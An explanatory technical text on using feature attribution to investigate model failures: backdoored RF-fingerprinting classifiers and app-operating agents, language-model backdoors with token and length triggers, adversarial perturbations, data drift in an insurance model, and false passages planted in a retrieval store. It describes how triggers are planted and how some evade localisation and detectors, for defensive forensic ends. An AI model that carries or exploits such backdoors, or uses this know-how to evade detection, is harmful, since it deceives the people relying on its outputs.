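Every transmitter has small manufacturing flaws, such as a clock that runs fast or an amplifier that distorts strong signals. These flaws leave traces in the radio wave, and radio-frequency (RF) fingerprinting trains a model to recognise a device from these traces. The model's input is a series of I/Q samples, pairs of numbers that give the wave's strength and phase (its position in its cycle) at successive moments. A feature is one moment or a short stretch of the signal, and an attribution map shows how much each feature contributed to the model's answer.

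Suppose a factory's receiver accepted 40 transmissions as coming from device 7 while device 7 was unplugged. The model that identifies devices may contain a backdoor, or somebody may have perturbed the signals. The radio channel, which is the set of paths that waves take to the receiver as they bounce off walls and machinery, may also have changed.

### A backdoor whose trigger was known

Chen and colleagues, who proposed combining attribution with trigger analysis, planted a backdoor in a classifier of this kind. The classifier was ResNet-34, a standard 34-layer network. Their data came from WiSig, a public collection of Wi-Fi recordings, and included 5,000 signals from each of 10 devices, with 1,024 I/Q samples per signal. For the trigger, they shifted the phase and scaled the amplitude inside one fixed time window, then relabelled the altered training signals as the target device.

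With a poison ratio of 0.15, the model identified clean test signals with 98.40% accuracy and attributed triggered signals to the target device 94.20% of the time. At a ratio of 0.50, clean accuracy was 96.91% and the backdoor's success rate was 97.98%. In either case, testing accuracy on clean signals would have given little warning of the backdoor. Chen and colleagues also trained a model to give a secret response to a special signal, as a watermark showing that it was the authorised one. A model with both the watermark and the backdoor kept both, so checking the model's identity would have given little warning either.

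The detector for triggered signals used the values in the network's last hidden layer, which are its internal representation of a signal just before the answer. t-SNE, a technique that places similar items close together, reduced these values to a simple map, and a support vector machine learned a boundary between clean and triggered signals. It classified signals with an accuracy of 0.9897. The experiment used no feature attribution, and the detector doesn't show which part of a triggered signal is responsible.

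The factory's investigator could not repeat the procedure as it stands. Chen and colleagues trained the support vector machine on signals labelled clean or triggered, and they had those labels because they had made the triggers themselves. The investigator still needs to find out whether the 40 signals contain a trigger. The method also requires white-box access. Standard t-SNE arranges a fixed set of items together and has no rule for placing a later signal on the map. Even a very accurate detector can mislead when triggers are rare. If it wrongly flagged 1% of clean signals, it would raise about 1,000 false alarms in a log of 100,000 clean transmissions.

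An investigator with only clean signals could measure how far the suspect signals lie from the clean ones in the hidden layer. Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) tested this method in *IDEA* on backdoored agents that operate apps from screenshots. With the threshold set to allow false alarms on 1% of clean steps, the method caught 99.9% of the steps on which an icon in a fixed corner had triggered the backdoor. It caught only 53.2% when the icon moved around the screen and the agent's planted task was to click it. Distance also does not distinguish a trigger from an input that is merely unusual, and a changed radio channel makes every signal unusual.

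### From an attribution map to a transplant

*SentiNet* (Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino, 2018) describes a way to look for triggers in images without having seen one before. An attacker who wants a sticker to work on many pictures has to make it strong enough to override whatever else is in them. The method therefore cuts the suspicious region out of one picture, pastes it onto others, and checks whether their labels change too.

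They located the region with Grad-CAM, an attribution method that uses gradients in a late network layer to produce a coarse heatmap. They kept the parts above 15% of the heatmap's maximum, removed areas that also supported other plausible labels, and pasted the rest onto 100 clean images. Because a large patch can change the network's answer just by covering the object underneath, they repeated the test with the same region filled with random noise.

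The test detected 365 of 368 successful attacks on a backdoored face-recognition network. On a road-sign detector that mistook stop signs with a yellow flower sticker for warning signs, it detected 114 of 134 successful attacks and wrongly flagged 19 of 145 clean images. On a network that nobody had tampered with, it also detected 333 of 338 successful attacks that used an adversarial patch, a pattern computed to fool an ordinary model. A successful transplant therefore shows that a region can control the model's answer, but doesn't prove that somebody planted a backdoor.

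At the factory, the investigator would proceed in four steps:

1. Align the 40 signals so that each transmission starts at the same position, and compute an attribution map for each with "device 7" as the output to be explained.
2. Look for a stretch that recurs. One simple measure is the share of maps in which a given moment ranks in the top 5%. If the maps had nothing in common, that share would be around 5% everywhere. A window where it reaches 90% deserves attention.
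3. Transplant the window from a suspect signal into clean signals from other devices, and count how many the model now accepts as device 7.
4. Remove the window from the suspect signals and see whether the model stops accepting them as device 7.

Let $x$ be a suspect signal, $c_j$ a clean one and $b$ the baseline. Let $m$ be a mask that is 1 inside the window and 0 outside it, and let $\odot$ stand for multiplication position by position. The transplanted signal $t_j$ and the signal $r$ with the window removed are

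$$t_j = (1-m)\odot c_j + m\odot x, \qquad r = (1-m)\odot x + m\odot b.$$

If the receiver classifies 90 of 100 transplants as device 7, but only 3 of 100 when the window contains noise, the content of the window causes the classification.

The window may still not be a trigger, because the evidence the model uses to recognise the real device 7 may also sit in one short window. *Generalizable and Interpretable RF Fingerprinting with Shapelet-Enhanced Large Language Models* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a fingerprinting model that relies partly on short learned waveforms. The shorter waveforms tended to fit the signals better, possibly because a device's fingerprint sits in short stretches. The investigator should therefore make the same maps for genuine transmissions from device 7 and transplant the same window from those. If the genuine window works just as well, the window may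 simply carry device 7's fingerprint.

An attacker can also make the trigger's location harder to interpret. *Physical Backdoor Attack Against Deep Learning-Based Modulation Classification* (2026) describes an earlier attack on RF fingerprinting that used explainable AI to choose the trigger's position. If such an attack puts the trigger in the window that already influences the model's output most, the attribution maps may highlight that window with or without the trigger.

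Cutting and pasting can fail completely on the kind of trigger that Chen and colleagues used, because their trigger transformed the signal and had no fixed content. Suppose, for simplicity, that each signal has one constant phase until the trigger raises it by 40° inside a window. A suspect signal might then have a phase of 10° outside the window and 50° inside it. If an investigator pastes that window into a clean signal with a phase of 30°, the step is only 20°, and in a clean signal with a phase of 50° there is no step. The transplant would fail even though the investigator had found exactly the right window.

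The investigator can fix this by transplanting the change instead of the samples. If each I/Q pair is written as a complex number, shifting the phase by an angle $\theta$ and scaling the amplitude by a factor $a$ multiplies each sample in the window by $a e^{i\theta}$. The investigator multiplies the clean signals' samples in that window by this factor and divides the suspect signals' samples by it. This requires a hypothesis about what the attacker did, which an attribution map cannot supply.

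### Triggers that move, spread or vary

Kou and colleagues provide some of the most recent figures on how often a search ends up in the right place. Their method collects candidate regions from the elements on the screen, an attribution map and a fixed grid, and keeps the four that rank highest in attribution. It blurs each in turn and picks the one whose removal moves the model's internal state the most. They tested five backdoors and measured location only where the alarm was correct:

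| Trigger and planted behaviour | Centre of the chosen region inside the trigger | Close overlap with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Icon in a fixed corner; click a fixed spot | 86.2% | 67.3% |
| Pop-up banner; click the banner | 99.3% | 0% |
| Icon at a random position; click the icon | 91.0% | 13.8% |
| Icon in a fixed corner; type the attacker's text | 49.4% | 32.3% |
| Faint pattern over the whole screen | 100%, trivially | 1.1% |

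"Close overlap" means that the region and the trigger share more than half of the area they cover together. The method usually found visible triggers but seldom outlined them well. The two backdoors with an icon in a fixed corner used the same icon in the same place and differed only in what the agent had learned to do. That difference reduced the share of correctly placed regions from 86.2% to 49.4%, so an investigator cannot assume that a success rate measured on one backdoor applies to another.

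When a pattern covers the whole screen, any location is correct but uninformative. Other triggers have a location but cannot be moved. In *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) planted four backdoors in an image classifier, each with a success rate above 99%. The attributions highlighted the trigger in all four. The researchers then turned each attribution map into a picture and gave it to the model to see whether the highlighted content was enough to produce the same decision.

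The transplant was enough for BadNet, which uses a fixed pattern, and for Dynamic, which varies the pattern's position, but not for InputAware, which makes a different trigger for each picture, or for WaNet, which slightly warps the picture. InputAware's triggers are designed not to work on other pictures, so a transplant should fail even when the model has a backdoor and the map is right. A failed transplant is therefore weak evidence that a model is clean.

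Some backdoor triggers have no specific content for feature attribution to highlight. In *CIS-BA* (2025), the trigger was the spatial relationship between ordinary objects, such as a person and an umbrella, and saliency maps showed no abnormal region. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) used the length of a language model's input as the trigger. When the researchers planted an ordinary backdoor triggered by the token "cf", integrated gradients concentrated on that token. With the length trigger, the scores spread over the words around and after the point where the input became long enough to activate the backdoor. Those words mattered only because they added length, so replacing them with others of the same length should leave the backdoor active.

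Chou and colleagues tested whether an attacker could deliberately hide a trigger from Grad-CAM. They optimised adversarial patches to fool the model while keeping the heatmap away from the patch, but even at the best balance, the patches achieved both goals only about 10% of the time. This result covers compact, reusable patches. According to the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), localisation methods assume such patches, and blended, distributed or input-specific triggers often bypass these methods.

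Newer tools are meant to relax that assumption. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Beyond Small Patches*, look for regions that cause misclassification by replacing them with generated content, using only black-box access. They tested blended, sparse and multiple triggers, and reduced attack success to as little as 1.16% while keeping clean accuracy as high as 87.87%. These best-case figures are encouraging for defence but less useful as evidence of where the trigger is, because a repair can disable a trigger even if it replaces far more of the image than the trigger covers.

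Investigators also can't look for recurrence when they know of only one incident. *Patcher* (2026) works from a single reported prompt and the unsafe response it produced. It scores each token (a word or piece of a word) by how sensitive the response is to it, then splits the tokens into a high-scoring and a low-scoring group. The split produces a high-scoring group even if the prompt contains no trigger, so the tokens in that group are only candidate triggers until someone tests them.

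*LLM Forensics* (2026) shows why the test matters by examining a backdoor that made a language model answer in French. Some internal features near the output had high attribution scores, which accurately reflected their role in producing French. But changing these features did not control the backdoor, so the scores were poor evidence of what had triggered it.

### Recognising a perturbed signal

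An attacker can leave the model unchanged and add an adversarial perturbation to the signal, which is a change computed to make the model fail and often too small to notice. The perturbation may cover the whole input and differ from one input to the next, so looking for features that recur across failures may not reveal it. Researchers have instead looked for signs of it in the overall shape of the attributions.

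*Explainable Deep Learning Based Adversarial Defense for Automatic Modulation Classification* (2025) provides the closest radio evidence. Its model identifies how a transmitter encodes data in its signal. The researchers attacked the signals at increasing strengths and computed Shapley values at 128 points. As the attack grew stronger, the values fell and more of them turned negative.

That pattern is less distinctive than it looks. When Shapley values explain the correct answer, anything that lowers the model's score for that answer, as fading or interference could, also lowers their total. The researchers also knew each signal's true label, while the factory's investigator knows only that the sender was not device 7. The researchers acknowledge that direct SHAP analysis of received signals is impractical without the true label.

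A detector that learns what ordinary attributions look like doesn't need labelled attacks for training. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of IoT Intrusion Detection via SHAP-Based Attribution Fingerprinting* (2025) applies this approach to a model that monitors network traffic. The researchers trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and rebuilds it, only on SHAP scores from clean traffic, then tested it on three kinds of adversarial attack. An investigator could assemble such training data, but the resulting detector would measure unfamiliarity, and harmless traffic from a new source may also be unfamiliar.

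High published detection rates also need checking. In *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation*, Ma and Ye (2025) retested AmI, a 2018 detector for face recognition. AmI finds the neurons tied to features such as the eyes and nose, strengthens them, weakens the others, and flags a picture if the model's answer changes. Its creators had reported detecting 97% of one kind of patch attack, but Ma and Ye got 19% with the default settings. They could match the reported figures only by lowering one setting from its default of 60 to values between 8 and 19, chosen separately for different attacks. The results also varied with the operating system and software framework.

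The original test contained no clean pictures, so it could not measure false alarms. Ma and Ye set the parameter to 5 and tried a different attack on 6,705 pictures. AmI flagged all 1,320 that fooled the face-recognition model, but also 4,948 of the 5,385 that did not, a false-alarm rate of 92%. An investigator who doesn't know the attack in advance cannot choose the setting that suits it.

*EnsembleSHAP* (2026) proves a lower bound on how many altered features must appear among the top-ranked ones, given a limit on how many an attacker can change. The proof applies to an ensemble that takes a vote among predictions, each based on a random subset of the features. The attacker can change only the votes of subsets that contain an altered feature, and has to win enough of those votes to change the result, which gives the altered features high importance. The guarantee doesn't cover an ordinary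 network such as ResNet-34, and when a small perturbation touches every sample of a radio signal, there is no altered region to find.

### A wrong answer without an attack

A model can also repeatedly accept the wrong device when nobody is attacking it. *An Adversarial-Driven Experimental Study on Deep Learning for RF Fingerprinting* (2025) trained a network to distinguish four transmitters, and it reached 99.95% accuracy on the training recordings. The researchers recorded the same transmitters again two hours later in a different location. On the new recordings, the network misidentified device 4 as device 3 up to 98.71% of the time.

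From the log alone, this would look very much like a backdoor, because it has one target and a success rate close to those in Chen and colleagues' experiment. The researchers call the behaviour an unintended backdoor because an outsider can exploit it. When their attacker recorded signals from the four legitimate devices and replayed them, the network accepted the replays as coming from one of those devices 95.96% of the time.

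Zhao and colleagues found that the ordinary effect can be large on WiSig. On one receiver's recordings of 130 devices, a ResNet-18 network correctly identified 95.79% of signals from the days it had trained on and 66.28% from other days. Their method reached 75.85% on the other days. A clean accuracy near 98%, like that of Chen and colleagues' model, therefore doesn't show how often a receiver will make mistakes on later days.

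Alternatively, the unknown device may resemble device 7. Han (2026), in *What Does an RF Fingerprint Identify?*, used 134 WiSig devices from four chipset generations to test how well a model could predict the generation of devices it had never seen. The model scored higher with the real grouping than with any of 999 random groupings of the same sizes. The signal was weak in absolute terms, and Han could not separate the effect of the hardware from that of the devices' positions during recording. Still, a receiver that relies partly on product family or position might accept a similar device in the same spot.

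### What each cause predicts

These findings suggest a typical pattern for each cause:

| | Backdoor | Perturbation | Changed channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the high scores fall | On the trigger, if it is compact | On a patch, or thinly over the whole signal | Often over the whole signal, or on the usual fingerprint |
| Recurrence | In every triggered signal | Varies by signal, unless the attacker reuses one pattern | As long as the conditions last, often with the same wrong device |
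| Removing the suspected cause | The wrong answer goes away | The wrong answer goes away | Correcting one window may not help; correcting for the channel may |
| Transplanting it to clean signals | Works if the trigger is reusable | Works if the pattern is reusable | Copying one window may fail; simulating the new channel may work |
| Trying it on a clean reference model | Little effect | May fool this model too | May cause errors, perhaps with a different wrong device |

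The clearest evidence of a backdoor is a compact pattern that recurs, still causes the error when copied into other inputs, and doesn't affect a reference model trained on trusted data. *Protocol-agnostic and Data-free Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models in RF Fingerprinting* (2025) shows how large the difference between models can be. Adding short bursts of noise to WiSig signals reduced accuracy by 0.75% when the model had no backdoor. After the researchers planted backdoors, the same bursts caused wrong identifications 89.7% to 98.8% of the time, depending on the model. STRIP, a standard detector that mixes a suspect input with clean ones and checks whether the answer stays the same, barely reacted to most of them.

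Kou and colleagues ran a similar control by showing the triggers to a clean agent and to agents with other backdoors. In most pairings, the alarm rate was about 1%. But one agent responded to another backdoor's trigger because both backdoors used the same icon, and the alarm sounded on 89.6% of those steps. The alarm detects that a backdoor is active, but it can't establish whether the person who displayed the icon also planted the backdoor.

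The predictions do not distinguish the causes in several situations. A reusable adversarial patch gives the same results as a compact backdoor for location, recurrence, removal and transplant. The reference model can distinguish them only if the patch also fools it, which may not happen if the attacker tailored the patch to the receiver's own model. A backdoor with a different trigger for each input resembles a series of one-off perturbations, since neither leaves a recurring pattern or survives a transplant. A changed channel can also direct errors to a single target like a backdoor, as it did when the receiver identified device 4 as device 3.

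Further attribution on the same 40 signals is unlikely to resolve these cases, but new recordings might. The investigator can transmit from known devices in the same places under the same conditions. If the receiver also mistakes several of them for device 7, a changed channel becomes the more likely explanation. If it identifies them all correctly, the cause is more likely to be in the 40 signals or the device that sent them. If there was a backdoor, the training data may still contain relabelled signals with the same phase step.

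A second receiver that recorded the original transmissions would be even more useful. A phase step that the sender put into the signal should appear in both recordings, while echoes from walls and machinery differ from place to place. If the step appears in only one recording, the investigator should examine that receiver, its surroundings and the software that wrote the recording.

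## When the data have drifted

The factory's investigator could test the receiver straight away by transmitting from known devices. Often nobody can check a model that soon. For example, an insurer might pay farmers in advance, based on a model's estimate of how much of their harvest drought will destroy. The insurer won't have the correct answers, or labels, until harvest. Until then, it has only the model's inputs and outputs.

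Suppose a model estimates the percentage of a field's harvest lost as $f(x_1,x_2) = 3x_1 + 0x_2$, where $x_1$ is the length of the field's dry spell in weeks, as measured by a soil sensor, and $x_2$ is the field's altitude. Altitude is an input but has no effect on the estimate.

### Comparing attributions instead of inputs

The insurer could compare this year's inputs with those in the training data. If its new customers farmed higher ground, this would raise an alarm about altitude, although altitude has no effect on the estimates. Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation Shift*, proposed comparing the attributions instead, in four steps:

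1. Compute the attributions for a set of old cases that the model did not train on, and for the new cases.
2. Train a second classifier to tell old cases from new ones using only their attributions.
3. Test it on further cases and calculate the AUC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen new case a higher score than a randomly chosen old one. An AUC near 0.5 is no better than guessing, so there is no detectable shift.
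4. If the AUC is clearly higher, look at the second classifier's coefficients. Large ones point to the features whose attributions have moved.

For a linear model with independent features, the Shapley value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = a_i(x_i - \mu_i),$$

where $a_i$ is the model's coefficient and $\mu_i$ is the feature's average in the training data. If the average dry spell was two weeks, a field with four dry weeks has an attribution of $3(4-2) = 6$. Now suppose every sensor reads one week higher. The same field reads five weeks, and its attribution is 9. The shift of 1 in $x_1$ has moved the attribution by 3. The attribution of $x_2$ is zero for every field, however much the altitudes change.

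The larger movement doesn't make the shift easier to detect, because the spread of the attributions also triples. If dry spells follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of two weeks, a shift of one week gives an AUC of about 0.64 with either raw readings or attributions. Monitoring attributions does spare the insurer an alarm about altitude, which the model doesn't use. An investigator might still want that alarm, since a sudden change in an unused input can mean that the customers or the data feed has changed.

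The calculation also requires the old baseline, because recomputing $\mu_1$ from the new data would cancel the shift. Altitude's attribution may not be zero if altitude is correlated with dry spells and the insurer uses the averaging form of the Shapley value, as in Sundararajan and Najmi's example.

### What the comparison detects

In one experiment, Mougan and colleagues trained a model to predict the product of two inputs, then changed the correlation between the inputs from 0 to 0.2 without changing the distribution of either. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which checks whether two samples of one variable come from the same distribution, found no significant difference in either input. The same test on the attributions gave p-values below $10^{-147}$ with 50,000 cases in each sample.

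Mougan's doctoral thesis, *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (Mougan Navarro, 2025), compares the method with several alternatives. One experiment gradually increased the correlation between two synthetic inputs. Another used US income data and gradually added people from an ethnic group that was missing from the training data. The figures below show how closely each method's signal followed the size of the change, with 1 being a perfect linear match:

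| What the method compares | Growing correlation, synthetic data | Growing share of a new group, income data |
|---|---|---|
| Attributions, with a second classifier | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Raw inputs, one at a time | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Raw inputs, with a second classifier | 0.18 | 0.95 |
| Predictions, by distance between distributions | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Predictions, with a second classifier | 0.96 | 0.96 |
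| Order of feature importance | 0.52 | 0.81 |

Raw inputs probably did poorly on the synthetic data partly because of the experiment's design. Testing one input at a time cannot detect a change in the correlation between inputs. The second classifier was a logistic regression, which relies on a weighted sum of its inputs, and a change in correlation alone doesn't alter the average of any such sum. A more flexible classifier might have detected the change from the raw inputs. On the income data, testing the inputs one at a time worked just as well as comparing attributions.

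Monitoring predictions was almost as sensitive as monitoring attributions in both experiments, but a shift in predictions doesn't show which features are involved. The distribution of predictions can also stay the same when the inputs change. For example, a model might add two numbers, one between 0 and 1 and the other between 1 and 2. If the two swap ranges, the distribution of the sum stays the same, but the attributions for both numbers shift.

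The features that the second classifier identifies need checking too. Mougan and colleagues trained a model on 2014 survey data from California to predict whether a person's commute took more than 20 minutes, then looked for shift in 2018 data from other states. They report the largest shift in Puerto Rico, with citizenship as the most important feature. For what appears to be the same task, the thesis reports the largest shift in Kansas and highlights place of birth, race and working hours.

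The AUC also has no universal threshold. In the thesis, one shift in the income data gave AUCs from 0.52 to 0.625, depending on the model and the second classifier. Very simple decision trees did not react to the new group. An investigator could estimate the AUC's normal range by repeatedly comparing samples from the old period with each other.

Comparing only feature rankings discards most of the information. In the insurance example, the dry spell ranks first and altitude last both before and after the shift. This loss can be serious. Zafar, El-Sharif and Khan (2026), in *FMMO*, added artificial noise to age and race in the COMPAS data, which researchers use to study predictions of reoffending. At the higher noise level, the model's false positive rate rose from 37.84% to 70.39% for the protected group and from 10.17% to 36.17% for the privileged group. Yet the SHAP explanations changed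 little, and age was not among the five most important features before or after. Zafar and colleagues compared lists of top features and their average importance, so their result doesn't show that the second-classifier method would also have missed the change.

### When only the correct answer changes

Suppose the farmers switch to a wheat that tolerates drought, so each dry week now reduces the harvest by 1% instead of 3%. For a field with four dry weeks, the model still estimates a loss of 12%, while the true loss is 4%. The attribution is still $3(4-2) = 6$, because the model, the input and the baseline are unchanged. This is concept drift without data drift, and no amount of unlabelled data would reveal it.

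Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, demonstrates the same limit for other monitors that work without labels. Using 1.37 million loans made through the platform Lending Club between 2008 and 2018, Solozobov trained a simple model on the 2008 loans and ran four monitors on its inputs, scores and confidence over the next ten years. In one scenario, he left the inputs alone and reversed up to 25% of the outcomes, swapping repaid loans and defaults. The monitors' readings did not change. This was inevitable, since the monitors don't use outcomes, but it confirms that unchanged readings are no evidence that a model is still accurate.

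All four of the same monitors triggered on the unaltered data every year from 2012 onwards, because borrowers and lending standards had changed so much since 2008. The combined alert was already at its maximum, so adding artificial damage could not raise it.

Concept drift can be detected with labels. After harvest, the insurer can fit a second model to the new outcomes and compare the two models' attributions for the same field. The new model would be $1x_1 + 0x_2$, and the field's attribution would be 2 instead of 6. Mougan Navarro tried a nonlinear version of this comparison, and it detected the changed relation between inputs and outcomes even though the distributions of inputs, outcomes and predictions had not changed.

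An investigator can use the same reasoning to check whether somebody has replaced the model. If an exact attribution method gives different scores for the same preserved inputs and baseline, the model or the software around it has changed.

### Dividing up a loss of accuracy

When labels arrive and show that the model has become less accurate, the insurer will want to know how much of the drop came from a change in the inputs and how much from a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes. Several methods split the drop between these two causes, and a small example shows how the methods differ.

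Suppose 80% of the insured fields used to be on clay and 20% on sand. The model made serious errors on 10% of clay fields and 40% of sandy ones, or 16% overall. This year half the fields are sandy. The error rate is still 10% on clay but has risen to 50% on sand, so the overall rate is 30%. Assume that fields on the same soil are otherwise alike. How much of the increase of 14 percentage points comes from the new mix of fields?

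*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) starts from a standard decomposition that changes the mix first. With the old error rates and the new mix, the overall error rate would be 25%, so the mix accounts for 9 points and the changed relation for 5. Changing the relation first would attribute 12 points to the mix and 2 to the relation, because the higher error rate on sand matters less when few fields are sandy.

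*Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2022) uses the Shapley value to average over the possible orders. The players are parts of the data distribution, and a coalition's value is the change in performance when only the parts in it have changed. In the example, the method attributes 10.5 points to the mix and 3.5 to the relation.

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, compare the old and new error rates on a shared distribution, which gives most weight to cases that are common in both periods. If $p(x)$ and $q(x)$ are the old and new frequencies of a kind of case, its weight is proportional to

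$$\frac{p(x)\,q(x)}{p(x)+q(x)}.$$

The shared distribution is about 68% clay and 32% sand. The changed relation accounts for 3.2 points. The other 10.8 come from the move from the old mix to the shared one and then to the new one.

| Method | Changed mix | Changed relation | Causal assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mix first (Singh and colleagues) | 9 | 5 | No detailed causal diagram |
| Average over orders (Zhang and colleagues) | 10.5 | 3.5 | A known causal diagram with every variable observed |
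| Shared distribution (Cai and colleagues) | 10.8 | 3.2 | No causal diagram |

All three divisions are arithmetically correct and require outcomes from both periods. The insurer could calculate the first row's 9 points earlier, because that figure uses only the new inputs and the old error rates.

An investigator needs the causal diagram to attribute a loss of performance to a particular variable. Zhang and colleagues show that the same loss can have opposite causal explanations. Suppose a model predicts $y$ as half of $x$. In one case, $x$ influences $y$, and the average of $x$ rises from 0 to 2. In the other, $y$ influences $x$, and the average of $y$ rises from 0 to 2. With the same amount of random variation, the average squared error increases by exactly 1 in both cases, but the increase is due to the change in $x$ in the first and the change in $y$ in the second.

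The researchers applied the method to a model that predicted deaths in intensive care. The model was trained on data from hospitals in the US Midwest and tested on data from hospitals in the South. The researchers had removed many older patients from the Midwest data, so they knew that the age distribution differed. The method attributed 29.5% of the loss in performance to age. When the researchers added older patients to the training data and retrained the model, the gap between the regions shrank by 36.6%. The method had identified a useful correction, although the true share of the loss due to age was unknown.

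Singh and colleagues test a limited set of possible explanations, so they don't need a full causal diagram. They also look for subgroups with large losses, which an average can hide. In 94% of simulated datasets, their method detected a change in inputs that harmed a subgroup, but it detected a harmful change in the relation between inputs and outcomes in only 56%. Investigators should therefore be cautious about a negative result for concept drift.

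### Explaining one drifted sample

The methods so far explain a change across many cases, but a malware analyst may have a single program that looks unlike anything in the training data. CADE, a system from 2021, was an early attempt to detect such samples and explain what is new about them. According to *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (2026), CADE's detector uses a neural network that learns to place samples of the same class close together and samples of different classes far apart. It then measures how far a new sample lies from the centre of a class and compares this with the median distance of the training samples in that class.

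CADE explains the result by looking for a small set of features that would bring the sample closer to the class if they had a typical member's values. Suppose known samples usually lie at a distance of 2 from the centre of the class, and a new one lies at 10. If replacing the value of the feature for sending text messages reduces the distance to 3, while no other replacement gets it below 9, that feature accounts for most of the difference. This explains why the sample is unusual, but not why the malware classifier gave it a particular label. One unusual sample is also weak evidence of drift, since it may be a one-off.

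CADE's successors changed both the features and the scoring. *Combating Concept Drift with Explanatory Detection and Adaptation for Android Malware Classification* (2024) presents DREAM, which can explain drift in terms of behaviours as well as individual features. In an intervention test, the researchers alter what the explanation highlights, then calculate the share of training samples that look more drifted than the altered sample. A high share means the change has made the sample look ordinary.

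*Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (November 2026) describes later approaches. One applies integrated gradients to a drift score for Windows malware. In another, Jurečková and Jureček compare the rules a program learns from original malware with those it learns from artificially evolved variants, to find the features whose values have changed.

*Thwarting Cybersecurity Attacks with Explainable Concept Drift* (2024) uses a simpler form of replacement to find features that an attacker has altered. It replaces the features of a drifted sample one at a time and selects the one whose replacement brings the sample closest to the training data. The method would select the same feature if its value had changed for a reason other than an attack.

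### Did the environment change?

One of Singh and colleagues' case studies shows how a difference in the way hospitals define their data can be mistaken for a difference in how their patients use emergency care. A model for predicting hospital readmissions was about 6% less accurate at a second hospital than at the one where it was trained. The method flagged the number of emergency department visits as a feature whose values and relation to readmission had both changed. The researchers checked how each hospital had extracted the data and found that the two had defined this feature differently. After they corrected this, changes in the inputs no longer caused a significant loss of accuracy in any subgroup.

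The insurer faces the same problem if dry spells appear to be a week longer than before. Four different causes would each move the average attribution by 3:

| Cause | Records that would support it |
|---|---|
| A drier season | Weather stations and satellite images show the same change |
| New customers in dry areas | The list of policies shows who joined, and fields insured in both years show no shift |
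| A change in measurement | Calibration and software records show an update, and running old sensor signals through the new software adds a week |
| Deliberate alteration | The sensor's memory disagrees with the insurer's database, or access logs show that somebody edited the readings |

Grouping the attributions by field, customer, sensor model and software version can help the investigator narrow the search. A shift that affects every sensor of one model on the day of an update suggests a change in measurement. One that affects only the fields of customers who share an agent deserves closer attention. But if somebody has moved the sensors to drier ground, the memory and the database will match, so the insurer will need soil samples from the fields.

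An attacker can also avoid changing the overall distribution by swapping readings between fields, so that some customers get longer dry spells and others get shorter ones. The set of attributions then stays the same, and the AUC stays at about 0.5. Solozobov warns that monitors based on distributions cannot detect this kind of manipulation. To detect it, the insurer would have to compare each field's reading with an independent record of the same field.

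Somebody could also manipulate the readings slowly, adding a tenth of a week every month until the total reaches a full week after ten months. With the same normal distribution as before, comparing one month with the previous one gives an AUC of only about 0.51. Comparing the tenth month with the original data gives 0.64, but a season that gradually became drier could produce the same figures. Dated copies of the readings would let the investigator compare each step with weather records from the same month. A drier season should appear in both, while an alteration in the insurer's database should appear only in the readings.

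## Which document produced a false answer

In the insurer's database, the altered item would be a number in a known column, but in a system built on a language model, it may be one paragraph among millions and may read like all the others.

Many of these systems use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). When someone asks a question, a program called a retriever turns it into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then searches a document store for the passages with the most similar vectors and adds them to the model's prompt along with the question. Anyone who can add text to the store, or to a website that feeds it, can plant a false passage. Unlike a backdoor in a radio receiver, this attack doesn't change the model's weights.

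Suppose a flood-relief office runs such an assistant on its own pages and local websites. Claims close on 31 March, but the assistant tells an applicant that they close on 30 April, and she files too late. The office wants to know which passage, if any, produced the wrong date.

### Turning passages into features

Each passage in the prompt is a feature, and an investigator switches it off by deleting it. The baseline is the question with no passages. Because the output is text, the investigator also needs a number to measure contributions against, and the usual choice is the probability of the recorded answer. A language model writes one token at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The investigator feeds the recorded answer back in and multiplies the probabilities of its tokens. For a question $Q$, a set of passages $S$ and an answer with tokens $r_1, \dots, r_m$,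 this gives

$$v(S) = \prod_{i=1}^{m} p(r_i \mid Q, S, r_1, \dots, r_{i-1}).$$

To explain only the date, the investigator keeps the words before it fixed and multiplies the probabilities of the date's tokens. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues do this in *ContextCite* (2024). If a closed model doesn't return probabilities, the investigator can rerun it on each set of passages and measure how closely the new answer matches the recorded one.

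It makes sense to calculate $v$ for the empty set first. If the model gives "30 April" a probability of 0.6 without any passages and 1 with all of them, the passages account for only 0.4. The other 0.6 comes from the model itself, perhaps from an old deadline in its training data.

### When either passage is enough

Suppose somebody planted two passages that both give the date as 30 April, and either one is enough to produce that answer. The probability of the answer is 1 if the prompt contains at least one of the passages and 0 otherwise.

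If the investigator removes either passage, the other still produces the answer, so the probability stays at 1 and the removed passage scores $1 - 1 = 0$. In the Shapley calculation, whichever passage comes first raises the probability from 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing. Each passage comes first in one of the two orders, so its average is $\tfrac{1}{2}(1 + 0) = \tfrac{1}{2}$.

Two passages might also work only in combination. One could state that flood claims close on the same day as storm claims, and the other that storm claims close on 30 April. The scores would then be:

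| Test | Either passage is enough | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one passage | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Show one passage alone | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 |
| Shapley value | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ |

In both cases, an investigator can use Shapley values to identify the passages, but not to determine how they combine. Running both of the simpler tests shows how they combine.

An investigator who removed only one passage at a time would measure zero effect each time and might rule out both. Suspicion would then fall on the model's training, and the office might blame the company that supplied the model. Deleting only one passage would not fix the problem either. Removing both at once would reveal the mistake, because the probability of the false answer would drop to 0.

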